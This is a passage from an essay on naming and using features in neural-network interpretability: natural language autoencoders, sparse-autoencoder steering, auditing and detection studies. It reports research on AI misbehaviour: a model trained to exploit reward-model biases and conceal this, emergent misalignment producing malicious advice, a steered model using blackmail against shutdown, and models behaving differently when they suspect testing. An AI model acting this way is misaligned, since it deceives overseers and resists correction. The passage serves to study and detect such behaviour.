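$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

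Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. Suppose each activation has only two entries. If they are (3, 1) and then (4, 1) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 2) and then (2, 2) in the rejected one, the direction (1, 0) meets the condition, because it gives readings of 3 and 4 against 1 and 2. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the sizes of $v$'s entries, which favours simple directions. (A direction made only of zeros would be simpler still, so the search has to exclude it.)

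Two filters then removed most of the directions. The first kept only concepts that another player could learn. This "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. A concept passed if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from a collection of human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 175 in every 10,000 survived both. Novelty in this sense isn't quite the same as being unknown to people.

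The human students were four grandmasters, each with a world title of some kind. They first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
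|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because results this mixed imply at least 0.3. The gain is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

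It is also unclear what the players learned. Studying AlphaZero's play may have just prompted them to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They ruled out a similar explanation for the student network by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The scores may also understate the learning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) mention in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, that players often discussed AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

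One of the concepts shows why naming them is difficult. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly exposed. Because of this, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

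In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. It isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. The researchers suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but that describes a lot of good chess. They admit that their explanation may be incomplete and that a truly new concept may need a new term. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, without a new term for it.

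### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words where existing ones do not fit. They accept that ordinary English may be able to describe any concept at length, but repeating a long description every time would be a nuisance. Without the word "house", people also could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A useful new word has to be general enough to come up often, unlike a word for the exact position of the chairs round one table, and specific enough to be informative, unlike "thing".

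They also think new words would help researchers avoid reading their own expectations into a feature. Researchers might label a neuron that follows the mood of a text "sentiment", but calling it sentiment-M, with M for machine, would make them less likely to assume that it matches what people mean by sentiment. The name is a compromise between an ordinary label and McDermott's G0034.

Their experiments add one new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding. Each training prompt is an ordinary request followed by a sentence such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. It is paired with one reply that fits the word's intended meaning and one that doesn't. In effect, the new word is a named constant whose value is a vector. Because the rest of the model is frozen, it processes prompts without the word exactly as before.

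Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this with seven concepts on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples the new word closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

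Gemma's replies averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for one new word averaged 1.2. Using the word closed 98 per cent of that gap, reducing the replies to about two sentences. The average across the seven concepts was 92 per cent, although a word for long answers closed only 36 per cent of its gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. Its training had included no definitions, but it described the word for deliberately wrong answers as indicating "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the new words and measured the gap again. Long descriptions, which another model had compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. Gemma's first suggested synonym closed only 25 per cent.

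Some synonyms worked for no reason a person would guess. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

For familiar concepts, a new word may not be worth training. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for short answers and another for answers suitable for children. The word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, and plain instructions closed 94.8 per cent. For children's answers, the word closed 69.2 per cent and instructions closed 85.7 per cent. When both words were in the prompt, the score for children's answers fell to 23.4 per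 cent.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations when they trained three words together. One of the three has no English equivalent. It stands for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the new word and 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. Of these experiments, this one came closest to creating a word for a machine's own concept, but only Gemma learned to use the word, and no person learned what kind of answer it describes.

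The earlier paper had tried to learn something in that direction by training a word on replies that Gemma itself had rated highly. It then asked Gemma for replies that were "extremely" or "extremely not" what the word meant, and Gemma gave them average ratings of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" what the word meant, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits its habit of giving refusals low ratings. This is a small discovery about Gemma that can be stated in ordinary English.

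### Concepts that nobody can grasp

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become more capable. They also doubt that people will ever be able to reason about some oddities of current models, such as when a meaningless word in a prompt completely changes the reply.

This may be true, but a failure to understand something is weak evidence that it can't be understood. The grandmasters saw only four worked examples of each of the two chess concepts on which they got worse, and a longer course might have helped. The AlphaZero study was also unlikely to find concepts that humans can't understand, because it discarded those that its student network could not learn. Even a concept that every grandmaster failed to learn might become clear with a better explanation, as the inverse square root trick did.

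### A paragraph for every activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the **natural language autoencoder** (NLA), an attempt to describe features that need more than a name. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is English text.

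Suppose Claude is writing a couplet and has reached the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". If it has already selected "rabbit" as the next rhyme, the activation might represent a comic poem, an animal and a plan for the next line all at once. Each part is familiar, but English has no single word for the combination.

The method uses three copies of the model. The first is the frozen original, which supplies the activations. The second, the **verbaliser**, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation, with the activation itself inserted where the embedding of a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The third copy, the **reconstructor**, consists only of the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, without seeing the original text, and turns it back into a list of numbers. Training tries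 to make the following error small:

$$\text{error} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the error directly. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

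When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. They therefore first trained both copies on descriptions by another Claude model, which read passages of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of these descriptions.

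The researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the **fraction of variance explained**, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training, when the reconstructions still missed 20 to 40 per cent of the variation.

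### From a rabbit to a mouse

The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the couplet's first line mentioned a rabbit several times. To test whether the model was using this information, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations. The researchers then scaled the difference between these activations and added it to the model's real activation at the line break.

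The researchers changed what the model wrote by editing a description in plain English. Without the edit, the second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". With it, one version ended in "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit could have merely made the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers tried another case in which the edited word could not appear in the answer. They asked Claude for an odd number, but a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, odd answers became more common.

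They take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector may have acted like an instruction in the prompt. It could have changed a belief, a representation of the task or just a tendency towards certain answers. The experiment is also fragile and does not seem to work on the public version of the model.

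### Using the descriptions to audit a model

The descriptions have helped researchers diagnose problems in a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model switched languages, even before the word "vodka" came up in the question. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions did not have to be reliable, since the researchers could check the data.

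Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models score them higher when they contain chocolate. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind these habits.

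Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors that could not see the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions. Without them, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had latents for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

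This is a real but modest advantage for free text. The auditors still failed most of the time, and the descriptions did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits. An auditor that could search only the early training documents did well without the descriptions. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model being audited, so it had been trained on the Oxford documents too. It may have recalled the study from its own weights when an activation gave it a hint, rather than reading everything from the activation. Its descriptions can still give an auditor a lead, but this possibility makes them weaker evidence of what the activation contains.

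Anthropic also uses the descriptions to estimate how often Claude suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions indicated suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known programming test and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making test questions more realistic generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or a test's format would behave the same way, even if Claude had no belief about being tested.

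### The white jacket

The descriptions also contain many false claims. One for the couplet quoted the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming important findings by other means.

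Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text. Yet the descriptions were still very informative, since a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

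One of their examples suggests how both can be true. In the text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the description is right that the text is about somebody's real name, and the last two sound a little like "Grizzell". A reconstructor could use these clues to get quite close to the right activation.

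The figure of 76 to 93 per cent may exaggerate the problem, because Lek and colleagues compared the claims with the text that the model had read so far. A claim that correctly reported which word the model expected next would still count as unsupported if nothing in that text confirmed it. It is more worrying that when Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate for theirs.

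### Why the text does not have to be true

The training error measures the difference between two activations, not whether the description matches the text or what the model is doing. If the verbaliser wrote "mouse" whenever the activation represented a rabbit, and "rabbit" whenever it represented a mouse, the reconstructions would be just as good, provided the reconstructor had learned the same code. The numbering of SAE latents is arbitrary for the same reason.

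The descriptions stay in English mainly because of the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. So the information seems to lie in the meaning of the words rather than in details such as their order. But this test would not detect a swap of rabbit and mouse, because a French translation would preserve the mistake.

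Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. The philosopher Keith Donnellan gave a similar example about people, in which "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right person at a party even if his glass contains water. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev, in which the descriptions were enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

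True statements can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues imagine activations that point up, down, left or right with equal probability. If an activation points right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor cannot make a better single guess than before, and its expected error stays at 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations. In their tests, this kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims. The reward still depends on predicting the activation, though, so a false clue can be rewarded if it helps the prediction.

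### A comment instead of a constant

Free text can express more than a list of latents can, including how the latents fit together. A researcher who sees active latents for rabbits, rhymes and carrots has to guess the connection, whereas a free-text description can include the model's plan to end the next line with "rabbit". If the description is right, it is closer than the list to the thought logger that Chalmers wanted.

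The drawback is that these descriptions don't give the same thing a fixed name. The verbaliser's wording is partly random, so two descriptions of one activation will usually differ. A researcher can find every passage that activates the Golden Gate latent by searching for its number, 31164353, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to search the descriptions for references to languages to trace the model's representation of a user as Russian. To count the descriptions that expressed a suspicion of being tested, they needed another language model to judge each one.

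An NLA's description is like a comment beside a single 52 in the shuffling program. Each activation gets a new description, and editing it changes the model only at that point in the text. Each description is also around 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Comments may suit activations better than named constants do, since programmers don't name every value of a variable either. But anyone who wants to compare two conversations, or build a test for something from last week, needs a term that means the same thing both times. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a possible compromise, a method that scores candidate phrases of several words by how well each one matches an activation. A phrase can be more specific than a single word, and researchers can look for it again elsewhere, but the method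 can only find phrases among the candidates.

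## Does naming features help people check and change a model

Programmers name constants mostly to make code easier to maintain. A name such as `SALES_TAX_MULTIPLIER` makes the tax rate easier to check and change. The argument's fourth premise is that naming features brings the same benefits. Researchers have tried using labelled latents to check models and change their behavior, and have compared the results with those of methods that need no labels.

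### Turning a latent up

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate latent turned up. Whatever people asked, the model brought the bridge into its answer. The method is called clamping, and it holds a latent at a fixed value α on every token. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set it out, the SAE first makes its copy of the activation $x$, and the researcher notes what the copy misses. The researcher then replaces the latent's value $z$ with α, has the decoder make a new copy and adds the missing part back. Because only one latent has changed, this comes to

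$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction. So clamping just adds some amount of one arrow.

Changing one feature can change another when their directions overlap, as they do in the triangle of features A, B and C. Suppose A is present at strength 1, so that the activation is (1, 0), and a researcher clamps B to 2. The new activation is (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0, 1.74). The network's readout is now about 1.5 for B and 0 for A, although the researcher set only B. By contrast, changing `deckSize` to 78 in the shuffling program leaves `weeksPerYear` at 52. Directions in a real model usually overlap less than these three, but researchers often make large changes, and make them on every token. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "an exercise in controlled damage".

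The label "Golden Gate Bridge" correctly predicted what clamping the latent would do. But Anthropic had picked a latent with an unusually good label, and there was no practical need for a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge.

### A classifier that relied on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training examples, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers found the latents it relied on, judged which ones were about gender and switched those off. The classifier then relied much less on gender and identified professions much better.

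Gender and job always went together in the training examples, so no one could tell from the examples which latents were about gender and which were about the job. A person had to look at what each latent responded to and decide.

However, the task was easier than it seemed. Later work found that deleting words such as "she" from the biographies also worked well, and Marks agrees that this makes the result weaker evidence for harder cases. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that successes of this sort each come from a study of a single example, and that some of these studies make more rigorous comparisons with alternatives than others.

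In an online discussion with Marks, one participant doubted that developers would often be in this position, because those who can afford a lot of interpretability research can probably afford to collect biographies of male nurses. Marks thinks some data may be much harder to collect. For example, people might reward a model for answers they believe are correct. A model that gives correct answers and a model that tells people what they already believe will then earn the same rewards except when the people are wrong, and they don't know when that is. If a model had separate latents for the two strategies, developers could switch one off. That is a good reason to want named features, but the profession classifier experiment is far from showing that this would work.

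### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used latents to investigate emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers about one subject gives malicious answers about others too. They trained GPT-4o on thousands of questions with bad answers, each time on a single subject such as car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

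Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the training on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 with the most relevant increases. They then steered the model with each of these and found ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most notable one made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers when turned up, and suppressed such answers in the retrained models when turned down. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent, based on the texts that activated it.

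This is about as close as anyone has come to fixing a model by editing one line. But the researchers named the latent only after they had found it by comparing activations and confirmed its effect by steering, and both steps would have worked if they had called it G0034. Somebody who searched 2.1 million labels for "car maintenance" or "bad advice" would probably have missed it. The name is more useful as an explanation, because it suggests that the model had learned to play an unpleasant character, which would affect its answers on every subject.

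Wang and colleagues also repaired a model without using latents. The model had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and the misalignment disappeared after they trained it on 200 harmless examples.

### Steering compared with asking

The obvious way to get a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge is to ask it to. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and other methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts at a time from the published labels of SAE latents and tried to get each concept into answers to ordinary requests.

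A language model marked every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A fluent essay about the bridge therefore scores 0 if the user wanted a recipe.

The researchers also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is roughly the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

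| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (training one direction on marked examples) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best fits marked examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
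| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

The two SAE rows are the most informative about names. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose latents by how well they separated texts with and without the concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, so the label was often a poor guide to which latent to use. But these latents were no better for steering. Even a label that perfectly described when a latent is active could be misleading about the effect of increasing its activation.

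Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this with labels written by people, using the tags that users of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer websites give their own posts, such as "baseball". They matched the tags to latents that were active on the tagged posts, kept the 50 best matches that also seemed suitable for steering, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

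With these latents, steering on the larger Gemma model came close to the LoRA score in AxBench, although asking the model still worked better. Leaving out the check for suitability made only a modest difference, which suggests that a well-matched label helps somewhat in predicting a latent's effect. But these were the best 50 matches, so we can't infer much from them about the average latent. Their concepts may also have been easier, since asking the model worked better on them than on other concepts too.

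Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products, because it damages the model and language models can already follow instructions. They think steering is more valuable for testing labels. If turning up a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the texts somebody used to choose it.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

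A programmer who finds where a named constant is declared also knows where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact similarly shows where to edit it.

The usual way to locate a fact is causal tracing. A model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model no longer gives that answer. They then restore the original activations in one part of the network at a time. The fact seems to be in the part that does most to bring back "Seattle" when restored. Earlier researchers used this method to choose which layers to edit when they wanted to change a model's answer.

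Hase and colleagues studied GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Editing worked well in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts outside that range. The location tracing gave for a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. The researchers then tried several versions of the editing task closer to what tracing measures. In one of them, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

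Tracing isn't necessarily wrong about where the facts are. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, and later layers see only the total. An edit in one layer can therefore outweigh what another layer has added. A programmer could do the same to the shop's code when the tax rises from 5 to 10 per cent:

`total = total * 1.10 / 1.05`

If a line added after the original calculation corrects the total, customers pay the right amount, but `SALES_TAX_MULTIPLIER` is still 1.05. Programmers avoid such patches and edit the constant's declaration instead, because the next person to read the code will assume the constant is correct. A neural network has no such declaration, so anyone editing it has to find out by trial which changes work.

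Hase and colleagues looked at whole layers, but labelled features can have the same problem. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features from a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the SAE) that were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green" and made words for green more likely, so anyone would have given them the same label. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

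The two features differed in which later features they affect. The ineffective one was connected to features for web designers' colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The label "green" was accurate for both features but left out what the model used them for.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a particular question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be the right one. A score of 0 means it always put the right one first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing, when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, which are the evidence behind most labels. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature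 promotes and the later features it affects. Ten groups are very few, though, and the researchers had chosen them to be confusing.

Goel and colleagues found a more worrying example among features related to desperation. They tested these features in a story in which an AI model learns that somebody is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to use blackmail. Turning up one of the features made it use blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect. Judging by the features' connections, this one was about acting on desperation, while the others were about discussing it.

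### Detecting harmful requests

People who check a model often want to be alerted to certain requests, such as a user asking for help with a crime. A latent that meant "harmful request" would be ideal for this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for one in Gemma 2 in 2025.

The researchers made the test difficult. Some of the harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. They expected latents to help with unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental clues.

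The best single latent could not separate the training prompts. A detector with about 20 latents could, and it worked on new prompts of the same kind. It did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. A linear probe, which is one direction trained on the whole activation, was nearly perfect on both. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap between the detector and the probe. The SAE had also lost relevant information, since a probe trained on its reconstructions of the activations did worse than one trained on the originals.

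The probe has a name too, because people chose the concept of harmful intent and labeled examples of it before training. So the result reflects badly on naming latents after training but fairly well on choosing a name first, which also worked better in AxBench.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents failed. The SAE may have missed the model's concept of harmful intent, or the model may not have one, in which case the probe combines many related concepts. A commenter imagined that the model has a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which nearly always agrees with the human one. Someone would then need the model's concept to predict when the model will refuse, but the human concept to catch harmful requests.

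Marks also objected that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not produce better detectors than a probe, so the experiment may not have tested whether SAEs find the right concepts. He would rather have people read the latents and decide which ones the detector may use, as in the profession experiment. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but one this large suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts.

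The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority for this and other reasons, including other groups' failures and known faults such as latents that fail to activate when they should. The team did find latents useful for one thing in this project, which was discovering that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A detector could have learned that difference instead of harm. Even this may not require an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws about as well with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they compared SAEs with a strong alternative.

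### Looking for something unknown

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that these experiments tested SAEs on the wrong task. In AxBench and the DeepMind study, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could write a prompt or collect examples instead. An SAE is more useful to somebody who doesn't know which concept matters, because it provides a long list of candidates.

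In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on a news headline. They trained an SAE on headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model label them. A label might be "protests or actions of dissent". The researchers could then mark every headline that fits the label and check whether those headlines get a different number of clicks. This produced more statistically significant findings than several other methods, and people rated the findings as more helpful.

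After the last step, the latent no longer matters. A latent for famous bridges that misses most mentions of them would be useless for flagging them, but it could still prompt a researcher to look into bridges and search for them directly.

The same approach works on models. When researchers studied how a language model adds 36 and 59, they found one feature for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a final digit of 5, which together give 95. Few people would have thought to look for the first feature. In another study, latents helped show that the people whose ratings are used in training had often preferred toxic answers. Developers would want to know that before training a model on the ratings.

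This explains the results fairly well, although Peng, Movva and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts. It also greatly lowers the standard a name has to meet. A programmer expects `SALES_TAX_MULTIPLIER` to be right, whereas a researcher can treat a label as a suggestion about what to examine next. Marks is less enthusiastic about this use, and estimates that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability. He expects more from cases like the professors and nurses, in which people know what is wrong but lack the data to correct it.

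### What researchers used in 2026

Anthropic's researchers mostly use latents to investigate behaviour that somebody has already noticed. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe the usual procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which the model did something worrying and look for important latents that were active in it, such as ones that might indicate distress or a suspicion of being tested. They can then look for the same latents in other conversations.

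The procedure is unwieldy. If 100 latents are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 50,000 latent activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues averaged the model's activations over a whole reply before training an SAE on them, which leaves 100 active latents per reply. In one test, a model had to give the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and answered 95 instead of 88. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic. The SAE trained on averaged activations had a latent for wrong answers to number puzzles.

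The shorter list gives a better summary but omits details. Another language model preferred the shorter list as a description of the reply 77 per cent of the time. But when the model had to pick the right reply out of ten using only the active latents, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the shorter list and 95 per cent with the longer one.

Naming every feature is no longer the main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on breaking models down into understandable parts, but now gives more attention to safety work that could help within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends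 starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or training a probe, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

Developers also use simple methods for everyday monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by AI reviewers and investigators. For investigations, Anthropic can also use written descriptions of activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6. So people still attach words to activations, but they often choose a concept first or describe one activation at a time.

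### Maintenance by retraining

Some people would say that a network's maintainers don't need names for its parts. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, made an influential version of this case in the essay *Software 2.0* (2017). Like Steele, he treated the training data as source code, so the programmer's job is to collect, correct and label examples. If a car fails to recognise stop signs behind branches, its developers add pictures of such signs, train the network again and test it on other pictures. Nobody has to know which weights changed, just as few programmers read the machine instructions their compiler produces.

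This is how developers maintain most networks, and it often works. Only 200 examples were enough to repair OpenAI's misaligned model. Karpathy acknowledged that networks can fail in unexpected ways or quietly absorb biases from their data, but he thought their advantages would often outweigh these problems.

The usual reply is that nobody can test every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. Ordinary programs have too many inputs to test as well, but programmers can also read the code. Suppose somebody adds this line to the shop's program:

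`if price == 1234: total = 0`

Tests with a few hundred prices would probably miss the error, but a programmer reading the line would notice something wrong. A network has no lines to read, and a list of labelled latents is a poor substitute because it may leave out most features, as it did for most SAE designs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

Tests have a further weakness if the model can recognise them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 an influential case. The model behaved well in safety tests but often wrote that it seemed to be in one. Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions related to being tested, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. The researchers needed to know what the directions stood for, so this is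 a good example of a name helping people check a model.

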